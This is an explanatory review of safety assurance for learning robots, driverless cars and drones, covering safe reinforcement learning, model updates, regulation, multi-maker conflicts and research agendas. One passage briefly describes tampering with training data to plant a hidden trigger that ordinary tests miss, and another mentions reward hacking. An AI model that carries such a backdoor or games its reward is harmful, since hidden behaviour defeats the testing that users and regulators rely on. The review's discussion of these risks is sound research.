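The method was tested on a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The backup policy came from a physics simulator. In five training runs on the real car, the final policy earned roughly twice the backup policy's reward, and the car stayed within its safety limit throughout.

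This is an advance because the car learned on hardware instead of in a simulator. But five runs without a failure can't rule out, at 95 percent confidence, a failure rate as high as 45 percent, so most of the assurance has to come from the theorem. The theorem limits only the average penalty per episode, so if a collision counts as 1 point and the limit is 0.01, the robot may crash once in every 100 episodes. The method also needs someone to reset the car after each episode, which nobody can do for a car in traffic.

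Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the probability of leaving a safe region at any time in an episode. This is closer to what a safety case needs, because one long collision and ten short ones can have the same total cost. Their theorem keeps violations small during training, provided that each update of the policy uses enough trial runs. One of its conditions is

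*N* ≥ 2*mB*² ln(4*m*/*η*)/*ε*²

for a policy with *m* parameters, where *B* limits the size of each entry in the estimated gradient, *η* is the accepted chance of failure per update, and *ε* is the sampling error. With 100,000 parameters, *B* = 1, *η* = 10⁻⁶ and *ε* = 0.01, that comes to 53 billion runs per update. Mestres and colleagues transferred policies from simulation to a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone without further training, and acknowledge that their practical version does not meet all of the theorem's assumptions.

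### Why some prior knowledge is unavoidable

A robot that knows nothing about an untried action cannot rule out that the action is fatal. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes safe exploration without prior knowledge as generally "ill-posed".

A modest assumption can let a system safely try actions it hasn't tested. Suppose a robot arm must not push against a pad with more than 140 newtons of force, and it measures 60 newtons when pushing at 0.2 metres per second. If the force rises by at most 400 newtons for each extra metre per second, the arm can safely try 0.4 metres per second, because the force there cannot exceed 140 newtons. If it measures only 100 newtons at that speed, it can go on to 0.5. The guarantee no longer holds if a steel bolt behind the pad makes the force rise faster than assumed.

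Vignola and colleagues put prior knowledge into a set of simulated models of the robot and accept a policy only if it is safe in all of them. They tested their method on a race car, starting with recordings of real drives. In three runs, it improved on the initial policy and kept to the limit, while a version that relied on the average prediction had higher collision costs. Their proof can require a very large number of models, but far fewer were enough in practice.

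Their theorem guarantees only the best policy that the robot can reach through a continuous series of safe ones. A drone that flies steadily at low and high speeds but shakes itself apart in between might never learn to fly fast.

### Freezing the model

Robotaxi developers largely avoid these problems by not letting their cars learn on the road. The cars record what happens, and engineers use the recordings to retrain the networks in a data centre, test the result, and send the same frozen version to the whole fleet. Miles driven with earlier versions are weaker evidence about the safety of the new one, but the engineers know which version they tested.

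Freezing a system delays improvements. Waymo's correction for school buses reached its cars six to eight weeks after the first event the company traced to the fault. Freezing also prevents individual systems from learning, so a feeding robot cannot work out by itself how one person swallows. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2020), in *Autonomics*, count self-adaptation among the five functions that make a system autonomous. It can mean getting around an unfamiliar obstacle by trial and error or learning over a lifetime.

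A frozen machine can still adapt within limits that engineers have tested. For example, a car can estimate how slippery the road is and brake earlier, and its developers can check the braking rule in advance for every value in a fixed range. Memory is harder to limit. If a household robot writes notes about its owner and feeds them into a frozen network, its behaviour can change even though the network stays the same, so the safety case has to cover what the robot may remember.

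### How regulators treat planned changes

American regulators can approve some changes to a medical device in advance. In a "predetermined change control plan", the manufacturer specifies what it may change, how it will test each change, and what the risks are. The maker of the scan reader could get approval to retrain the network for a new scanner, provided that missed treatments stay below a fixed limit. It could then release the update without a new application.

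Repeated testing is the weak point because it raises the chance that an unacceptable version passes by luck. If a manufacturer tests 20 unacceptable versions, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop organised by Rajeev Alur, identifies a significant unmet need for statistical tools that allow retraining as new patient data arrive while preserving rigorous evaluation.

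The EU's AI Act similarly allows a high-risk system to keep learning without a new assessment if the changes stay within what the provider described at the first one. For cars, UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to have an audited process for software updates and to seek approval before an update that affects the vehicle's type approval. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning in aviation covers only models that do not learn in service. The EU's new machinery rules, which apply from January 2027, require a self-learning machine to stay within its defined task and movement space. For a robot behind a fence, engineers can enforce those limits with a conventional monitor.

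### Two correct rules that do not fit together

A system that has stopped learning can still encounter another whose designers made different choices. Alexander and colleagues feared that cars from competing manufacturers could each be safe alone but unsafe together. They compared this to automated trading, where simple programs reacting to each other can make prices crash.

Consider two makers of warehouse robots. Maker A's robots let a loaded robot cross an intersection first. Maker B's let the robot coming from the right cross first. Either rule works in a warehouse that uses only one make. The table shows what happens when one robot of each make arrives and only one is loaded:

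| Robot A | Robot B | A's decision | B's decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded, on the right | Empty, on the left | Go | Wait | Safe |
| Empty, on the left | Loaded, on the right | Wait | Go | Safe |
| Loaded, on the left | Empty, on the right | Go | Go | Possible collision |
| Empty, on the right | Loaded, on the left | Wait | Wait | Both blocked |

Both robots have followed their rules correctly in every row. In the third row, each predicts that the other will give way. If they detect the conflict when both are 1 metre from the crossing, they cannot stop before reaching it, because they need 1.6 metres to stop from 2 metres per second.

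Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. If ten makers each have five software versions on the road, those 50 versions form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Every new release has to be tested against all the others.

### Robotaxis that block each other

On 6 December 2025, three Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco and kept residents from leaving. Two had made "minor contact at low speed" while turning around, according to the company's statement in KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*. The third, coming the other way, appeared to have stopped when it detected them, according to ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025). Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* describes a milder case, in which two Waymos faced each other without moving until one turned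 right.

These incidents show that identical software does not prevent blocking, but they are not evidence about different designs, because all the cars came from one company. In 2024, Waymos in a San Francisco car park repeatedly honked at each other at night because a feature for warning other drivers reacted to the company's own cars. Waymo could fix that with one update, whereas two competing companies would have to agree on whose car should change.

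Similarly, the San Francisco power cut showed that stopping when unsure, a sensible rule for one car, works poorly when a thousand cars follow it.

### What shared rules and messages can guarantee

With a shared rule, engineers can prove safety without testing every pair of vehicles. Each maker shows that its vehicle obeys the rule, and engineers prove once that vehicles obeying it cannot collide. If both makers' warehouse robots gave way to the right, the cases in the third and fourth rows of the table would be safe. Four robots arriving from four directions would still block each other, since each would have another on its right, so the rule also needs a way to break ties.

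One way is for each robot to wait a random length of time. If each picks one of five waiting times, the chance that two robots pick the same one is 20 percent, and the chance that they do so three times in a row is only 0.8 percent.

Everyone also has to know which instruction takes priority when two conflict. In 2002, as two aircraft approached each other over Überlingen, Germany, their collision-avoidance systems instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend, but an air traffic controller had already told the first crew to descend. The first crew followed the controller and the second followed its system, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people. Pilots now have clear instructions to follow the collision-avoidance system.

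Radio messages help, but if any message can be lost, no fixed number of them can confirm to both cars that they agree. If car A sends "I will go first", it has no confirmation that car B received the message until B replies. B then has no confirmation that its reply arrived, and the same is true for whichever car sends the last message.

Engineers get around this by designing the system so that a lost message does not cause a collision. Car A enters the junction only after it receives B's confirmation, and B waits after sending it. If the confirmation is lost, both cars wait, which may block the road.

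### Drone traffic management

Drone operators can use a shared traffic service to resolve conflicts between their flight plans before take-off. Each operator reserves volumes of airspace for set periods. An operator whose plan overlaps an existing reservation must change the plan, unless its flight has higher priority. If every aircraft is registered and stays inside its volumes at the right times, no two can collide.

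The reservation has to allow for delays. A drone that flies 3 kilometres at 15 metres per second needs 200 seconds. A headwind that slows it to 12 metres per second makes it 50 seconds late, so a 30-second margin would not be enough. Larger margins leave less room for other flights.

NASA and the FAA tested such services for several years, ending with flights over Reno and Corpus Christi in 2019. In 2024 the FAA allowed the delivery companies Wing and Zipline to share airspace near Dallas by exchanging their flight plans, without observers on the ground. These projects show that the method can work when companies cooperate, but they are weaker evidence that it would work in a crowded city with dozens of operators.

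A shared drone traffic plan may not prevent collisions involving pilots or obstacles outside it. In January 2025, a privately flown drone entered closed airspace over Los Angeles and tore a hole in the wing of a firefighting aircraft. In October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Arizona within minutes of each other. Neither the hobby pilot nor the crane was part of such a plan. A central plan can also contain errors. In December 2024, drones in a light show over Orlando collided and fell, seriously injuring a boy. Early findings pointed to mistakes in preparing the flight paths.

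Alexander and colleagues considered having a central authority simulate all the systems together. They doubted that the authority could make the simulation accurate enough, keep up with software updates, or resolve conflicts without favouring the first company on the market. Reserving airspace avoids much of this difficulty, because the service only has to know where each drone will be. Fairness is still a question wherever the first operator to file a plan keeps its slot.

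### New computing hardware

The 2018 worry about hardware is now only partly justified. One concern was multicore processors, whose cores share memory and can slow each other down. A braking program that takes 8 milliseconds when running alone might take 13 when another core is busy, and miss a 10-millisecond deadline. EASA and the FAA have since published guidance on finding and limiting this interference in aircraft, so controlling it is now ordinary, though laborious, engineering.

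Graphics processors, which run most large neural networks, may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding makes the result depend on the order. In standard double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Two runs on the same image can therefore produce slightly different outputs, and occasionally different final decisions. Developers can keep the order the same, but the network then runs more slowly. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate networks of nerve cells, have been used so little in safety-critical systems that the old caution still applies to them.

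### What mathematicians have proved impossible

Alexander and colleagues gave reasons for doubt but did not claim a proof. Some related problems have been proved impossible to solve. The best-known proof, which goes back to Alan Turing, shows that no checker can decide for every possible program whether it will ever do something forbidden. If such a checker existed, someone could write a robot controller that runs the checker on its own code. The controller would drive into a wall if the answer was "safe" and stand still if it was "unsafe", so the checker would be wrong either way.

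This result rules out a universal checker, but it does not stop engineers from proving that a particular controller is safe, and they can choose to build only controllers they can prove safe. The result also assumes unlimited memory. A controller with 100 bits of memory has about 10³⁰ possible states, so a checker could in principle examine them all, although no computer is fast enough to do so one by one.

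Similarly, no algorithm can determine whether every machine that combines continuous motion with switching between modes is safe, or do the same for every group with an unlimited number of members. An algorithm does exist for machines whose only continuous quantities are clocks that run at the same speed, if the program only compares those clocks with fixed numbers. For groups, a rule that keeps each car a safe distance from the one in front can be proved one pair at a time, so the proof holds for any number of cars.

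No comparable proof exists for side effects or reward hacking. Nobody yet knows how to write down everything that people in a home would want a robot to leave alone, and it may turn out to be impossible.

### Which class these problems fall into

Updating a frozen model in a car, drone or robot is a problem engineering can solve when the change is small and the maker can repeat the relevant tests. Engineering can also solve the problem of learning in service when a conventional monitor keeps the machine away from people, as with a robot arm behind a fence or a drone in a netted test area. Learning in service remains unsolved for cars on public roads, drones above people and household robots, because nobody can supply the prior knowledge that the safety guarantees require.

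Ordinary engineering can let robots from different makers share a warehouse safely if one controller directs them all. It can do the same for drones if every aircraft uses the traffic service and reports its position. If some aircraft don't, each drone needs costly sensors to find them. For cars, shared rules for distance and right of way can prevent many conflicts between makers. Testing the remaining combinations takes a lot of resources, and nobody knows how to predict everything that thousands of independently designed cars might do together in an emergency.

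## How the research agendas rank the problems

In 2018, when driverless taxis had no crash record to learn from, Alexander and colleagues sorted the safety problems by how close each was to being solved. Between April 2024 and February 2025, six other groups of experts listed what is missing. Their lists overlap a good deal, but the groups disagree about which research should come first. Only one group set dates for its goals, and none sorted the problems by how close they were to a solution.

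### Ten gaps, according to the National Academies

The National Academies convened a committee that had to reach a consensus, and it worked from what experts knew at the end of 2024. It lists ten research gaps, arranged by topic:

1. Tools for specifying and collecting training data. The data act as the component's specification, yet most machine-learning research starts with data that somebody has already collected.
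2. Public benchmarks for safety-critical tasks. ImageNet drove progress in image recognition, but few comparable collections exist for safety.
3. Learning algorithms, and a theory behind them, for changing conditions. Standard theory assumes that the mix of inputs never changes.
4. Ways to prevent or detect shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a coincidence in its training data.
5. Explanations that need less labour. Existing methods can show which part of an image or which training examples led to an output, but people have to study the results one at a time.
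6. A general way to represent uncertainty about complicated predictions, such as the paths of all nearby road users.
7. A general way to calibrate that uncertainty, so that a network that is 90 percent sure is right 90 percent of the time in real use.
8. Verification methods that work on larger networks, and new approaches that don't depend on scaling up the old ones.
9. Evaluation of whole systems throughout their lives. Researchers mostly evaluate separate components before release.
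10. Metrics and guardrails for particular tasks, because a general accuracy score reveals little about safety.

The second and third gaps involve a different way of setting a learning task. Developers normally train a network to make few errors on average, over one fixed mix of situations. The committee proposes dividing the data into scenarios and estimating how much harm an error could do in each. The total risk is then

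*R*(*p*) = Σ *pᵢeᵢhᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is how often scenario *i* occurs, *eᵢ* is the error rate in that scenario and *hᵢ* is the harm an error causes. This risk must stay below the tolerable level for every plausible mix of scenarios.

Suppose, for illustration, that a car seriously injures one person per 100 million encounters in daylight and 100 per 100 million on rainy nights. If rainy nights account for 5 percent of encounters, the yearly average is about 6 injuries per 100 million. In a wet winter, when they account for 30 percent, the average is about 31. If the tolerable level is 10, the car meets it on the yearly average but exceeds it in the wet winter. A developer could make the car always drive as cautiously as it would on a rainy night, but the National Academies warn that a single solution for all conditions may be so conservative that it performs poorly. They suggest research on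 systems that switch between models as conditions change.

Shortcut learning is hard to rule out completely. If most pedestrians in the training images are on crosswalks, a network may learn to detect crosswalks instead of people. An engineer who suspects this can collect images of people elsewhere. But showing that no such correlations remain requires causal methods. These often need controlled experiments, such as placing a person in a scene and changing nothing else, which are difficult to arrange in traffic.

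The sixth gap exists because the usual description of uncertainty, a bell curve, fits many predictions badly. For example, two seconds from now, a pedestrian at the kerb may still be waiting there or may be 3 metres into the road. If both are equally likely, a single bell curve centres on 1.5 metres, where the pedestrian will be in neither case. Calibration is easier for cars than for many other machines, because a car's sensors record where the pedestrian went within seconds, and the system's confidence can then be corrected. Engineers have good methods for calibrating simple predictions, but they still improvise for complicated ones.

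The committee concludes that closing these gaps requires a new engineering discipline. Machine-learning researchers would study how their components affect the whole machine, and safety engineers would learn to work with components whose behaviour is learned from data.

### A roadmap that extends past 2040

Farrell and colleagues organised a five-day workshop at the Lorentz Center in the Netherlands in June 2024 and published the results two years later. The 30 participants came mainly from research on formal methods (using mathematics to specify and check software) or on robots and software agents. The report lists no funder.

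It separates unresolved challenges from those that academic techniques can already meet, though industry rarely uses the techniques for them. These techniques include proving properties of decision-making software, monitoring a robot while it runs, and giving each part of a machine a contract. In the warehouse robot, the detector guarantees that it reports any person at 3.7 metres or more, and the brake controller guarantees a stop in time if the detector meets its guarantee. Engineers can then check each part with whatever method suits it.

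Contracts become much weaker when the guarantee for one part is only a probability. Suppose the detector misses one person in 10,000, the planner is proved correct, and the brakes fail once in a million stops. The chance that the robot fails to stop is then at most about 1.01 in 10,000, nearly all of it from the detector. A better proof of the planner would not lower that chance. There is also no agreed way to combine different kinds of evidence, such as a proof about a planner, 10,000 simulated runs and 20 physical tests, into one level of confidence.

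To produce the roadmap, the participants split into three groups, and each filled in a blank chart by answering what the future should look like, how to get there and what the milestones are. The organisers merged the charts. Because the result lacked clear deliverables, the report adds some as a starting point:

- **Within 10 years:** benchmark case studies, standard terminology, standard scoring rubrics and templates for safety evidence.
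- **In 10 to 20 years:** languages for writing component contracts, automatic generation of monitors from specifications, reusable patterns for safety cases, and tools that work together.
- **After more than 20 years:** systems that monitor and verify themselves, broad regulatory acceptance, and certified "neuro-symbolic" systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules.

The items listed for the first decade help researchers compare and communicate their work, but would not by themselves make a machine safer. The dates also fit cars poorly, because regulators have already approved driverless taxis and adopted global rules for driverless cars without waiting for machines that verify themselves. The long timetable makes more sense as a forecast of when formal methods could provide most of the safety argument.

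### Four other groups

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) runs the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems research programme with two private funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. In February 2025, about 80 people, including researchers the programme supports, met for a day in Philadelphia. *Science of Safe AI* summarises the conclusions of the meeting's four working groups on defining safety, designing for it, analysing it and defending against attacks. It calls on developers to make safety a design goal from the start, on a par with accuracy.

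The group on attacks raised a danger that most of the other agendas cover only briefly. Someone who tampers with a robot's training data could teach it to do something harmful when it receives a secret signal. Ordinary tests would miss this unless they happened to include the signal.

The report also argues that governments should fund this research, because companies find it hard to make money from safety. The argument is plausible, although many of its proponents depend on such funding. It is stronger for basic theory, which every company could use but none wants to pay for, than for robotaxis, whose operators can lose their permits after a few bad incidents.

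*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues) reports on a week of discussion in April 2024 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a publicly funded computer-science centre in Germany. Many participants were engineers from industry, and the report doesn't name who said what, so that they could speak freely. The participants concluded that better machine learning cannot solve the safety problem alone. In their view, the field lacks a "fault model" for learned components. Engineers know how metal fatigues and how conventional programs fail, so they know what to test, but they have no comparable theory of how and why neural networks fail.

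Leahy and colleagues report the consensus of a working group of the IEEE, an engineering society. The group's members came from industry, universities and government, and NASA, Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) supported the work. The group focused on the behaviour of whole machines and deliberately left the verification of neural networks to others.

One of its concerns is what a machine should do after a monitor raises an alarm. A monitor can detect that a car's brakes have weakened, but engineers have to specify whether the car should then brake earlier, drive only in easier conditions or stop altogether, and they have to verify that choice too. The group also imagines a machine that repeats its own verification when conditions change, and notes that someone would then have to verify the part that does this.

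At a workshop with British regulators in September 2024, Abeywickrama and colleagues asked what evidence would persuade the people who approve robots. A research partnership between the University of Manchester and the engineering company Amentum hosted the workshop, with a grant from the research council EPSRC. The regulators wanted physical tests as well as simulation, safety systems independent of the AI, and evidence in proportion to the robot's complexity. The group that discussed nuclear robots advised limiting safety claims to the parts that are actually autonomous.

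Regulators also wanted evidence that a human operator can step in effectively, which conflicts with the National Academies' objection to relying on people. An inspection robot can satisfy both by stopping and waiting for its operator, but a car at motorway speed can't.

### Programmes with a longer life

Some agendas guide a continuing programme of work. A roadmap from SafeTRANS, a German association of companies and research institutes, orders machines by increasing ability. It starts with single automated functions, followed by machines that complete whole missions, machines that cooperate, and finally "autopoietic" systems, which extend their own abilities. Like the 2018 scale, it puts machines that keep learning last.

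The University of York and Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity, started the £12 million Assuring Autonomy International Programme in 2018. Its best-known product is a guide to building a safety case for a learned component in six stages, from defining the component's role to checking it after installation. A successor centre opened in 2024 with £10 million. York writes guidance that developers can use now, tries it on real projects and revises it.

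For drones, the closest equivalent is the FAA's Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance (2024), which covers aviation as a whole. It treats systems that have finished learning separately from those that learn in service, and proposes starting with low-risk uses and moving to riskier ones as experience accumulates. Flying drones over empty land is an obvious low-risk use to start with.

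Public funding for this research is modest. In 2023, the NSF announced $10.9 million for the first round of its programme, and UKRI spent £33 million on a national programme on trustworthy autonomous systems. These sums are not directly comparable because the programmes differ in length and scope.

### What each agenda proposes

The table compares the four broadest agendas on six problems.

| Problem | National Academies | Farrell and colleagues | *Science of Safe AI* | Troubitsyna and colleagues |
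|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements for learned components | Specify which data to collect | Create new specification languages | Combine absolute and statistical limits in one language | Refine requirements through repeated validation |
| Proof for neural networks | Scale up and look for other approaches | Combine proof, simulation and testing | Add symbolic reasoning to networks | Verify the monitors around the network |
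| Unfamiliar situations | Develop learning that adapts to new conditions | Let systems adjust as they gain knowledge | Extend guarantees to threats not seen in training | Detect them and plan a response |
| Testing | Evaluate whole systems in use | Share case studies and scoring rubrics | Build benchmarks that change over time | Link component scores to vehicle safety |
| Approval | Write new standards and test methods | Reuse templates for evidence | Develop new forms of certification | Update safety cases with field data |
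| Attacks | Treated as a risk, with no gap of its own | Treated as one quality among many | One of four main topics | Design safety and security together |

### Larger proofs or other methods

Researchers who want to scale up verification argue that only a proof covers every permitted input and that annual competitions openly measure their progress. They can point to quick results, such as the 2026 proofs for VGG-16, a network the National Academies had considered a challenge a year earlier.

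Troubitsyna and colleagues doubt that formal models of neural networks will ever be feasible, because networks have too many dimensions and because safety requirements describe people and vehicles, while a network processes pixels. The participants would use proof on software that plans paths or makes decisions, where they had seen it work.

The argument about pixels is the stronger of the two. Computing costs have fallen and algorithms have improved, but neither has helped anyone define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Scaling up is therefore a good investment for controllers and mid-sized networks, whose requirements engineers can write down, but a poor one for the vision system of a car driving in a city.

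Farrell and colleagues and *Science of Safe AI* both favour neuro-symbolic systems as the alternative. In such a system, a neural network might recognise objects and explicit rules might determine how the system responds to them. Engineers can inspect the rules and prove things about them. But if the network mistakes a picture on the side of a moving bus for a person, the system will respond as if a pedestrian were crossing the road, even if its rules are correct. The design makes such an error easier to trace but does little to prevent it.

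### Better components or better architecture

Most of the ten gaps that the National Academies list concern the learned component, its data or its estimates of its own uncertainty. They say that developers must redesign learned components to maintain verified accuracy throughout their operating conditions, but that these components will never be perfect, so system design must also allow for errors.

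Troubitsyna and colleagues put more weight on system design. They argue that safety is a property of the whole machine, so a "safety metric" for a neural network is a contradiction in terms. They would surround the network with conventional checks, such as whether its outputs are plausible over time. If the network's output shows a pedestrian moving 5 metres in a tenth of a second, it must be wrong, because that implies a speed of 50 metres per second.

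They also acknowledge three drawbacks. A conventional safeguard gives up much of the flexibility that made the network attractive, a strict monitor can restrict the machine too much, and some tasks may have no rule that a monitor could apply. Engineers must also decide in advance which takes priority when the monitor and the network disagree. If the monitor always does, the car will respond to its false alarms, but letting the network overrule it removes the monitor's guarantee.

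The better choice depends on how simply a machine can detect danger. Architecture is enough for a drone in a geofence, but a city car's monitor also has to recognise people, so its components have to improve first. Research on components without a system in mind has a weakness too, because an accuracy score counts all errors equally even though some are more dangerous. In an example from Farrell and colleagues, a car that misreads a give-way sign as a stop sign loses a few seconds, but one that misreads it as a 30-mile-per-hour speed limit may drive into the junction.

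### A general theory or one application at a time

The case for general theory is that it would keep separate projects from repeatedly solving the same problem. The National Academies observe that each new kind of prediction seems to need its own way of representing uncertainty. A method that worked for tumours, traffic and pedestrians would save much of that effort. Some Dagstuhl participants made the stricter argument that, without a tested theory of what makes a network reliable, a developer can follow every step of a process and still not know whether those steps matter.

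Other researchers argue that safety has no meaning apart from a particular use. *Science of Safe AI* compares a robot that spills water in a laboratory with one that spills it in the home of a person who needs assistance. A general method would have to treat these cases differently, which requires knowledge of the application. Working with real machines also reveals problems that theorists overlook.

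However, a single application can provide less evidence than it seems to. Farrell and colleagues describe DAISY, a system that helps hospital staff decide how urgently emergency patients need care. Clinicians helped design it, but nobody has yet tested it with real patients. It is therefore better evidence about how to write transparent medical rules than about safety in a crowded emergency department. The report recommends choosing case studies for the questions they can answer.

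Troubitsyna and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by using learned components first where failure does little harm, then building the theory from that experience. The FAA's plan is similar. This approach works well for drones and robots, which have many low-risk uses. Cars have fewer, because even a slow delivery vehicle shares the street with children.

### What has changed since 2018

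| Problem | In 2018 | In the later agendas | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting inputs unlike the training data | Nearly solved for a hospital scanner | Open for streets and homes | The setting became harder |
| Validating a trained network | No clear solution | Still open | Better tests, but no accepted method |
| Explaining individual decisions | Oversold as proof of safety | A research goal for finding faults and assigning responsibility | The purpose |
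| Learning in service | At the hardest end | A long-term goal | The level of ambition |
| Machines from different makers | At the hardest end | Not among the National Academies' ten gaps | It receives less attention |
| New computing hardware | At the hardest end | Not among the ten gaps either | Regulators published guidance for multicore processors |

Detection of unfamiliar inputs appears to have regressed, but only because the later groups were considering machines in open surroundings. Leahy and colleagues add that existing detectors were not designed to distinguish a machine in such surroundings that is outside its intended conditions from one whose internal model of those conditions is wrong.

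The most striking change concerns systems that keep learning while in service. In 2018, such learning was a problem for developers to avoid. The National Academies now recommend research on systems that adapt in real time, and Farrell and colleagues list machines that verify themselves as a goal for the 2040s. These later goals are more ambitious, but the guarantees researchers have proved for learning robots would not hold on a city street.

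The agendas' lack of attention to how machines from different makers interact is harder to justify. This is probably because the agendas came from specialists in machine learning and verification, who mostly study one system at a time. The problem will grow as more companies put driverless cars and drones in the same cities.

### How much evidence lies behind the rankings

All these rankings rest mainly on expert judgement. The 2018 paper reported the views of a working group, and the later agendas came from committees and workshops. None of the groups estimated what solving each problem would cost or checked how accurate earlier forecasts had been. One subgroup at Farrell and colleagues' workshop scored qualities such as risk and regulation from 0 to 5, but it described the scores as subjective.

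Agreement among the agendas is also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because some of the same people contributed to several. Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis of the University of Manchester took part in the Lorentz Center workshop and co-wrote Leahy et al. and Abeywickrama et al., two papers that share a research grant. Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University attended both the Lorentz Center and Philadelphia workshops. People who spend their careers on verification are also likely to rate it as important.

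The agendas are also older than their publication dates imply. The Lorentz Center discussions took place two years before the report appeared. The agendas therefore include little about robots that run on large vision-language-action models, whose safety benchmarks mostly date from 2025 and 2026.

Measurements from the verification competitions and Waymo's crash and recall records support parts of the ranking. Researchers have no agreed measure of progress for most of the other problems. The scenario benchmarks that the National Academies propose would provide one for learned components by showing each year how far the risk in the worst conditions had fallen.
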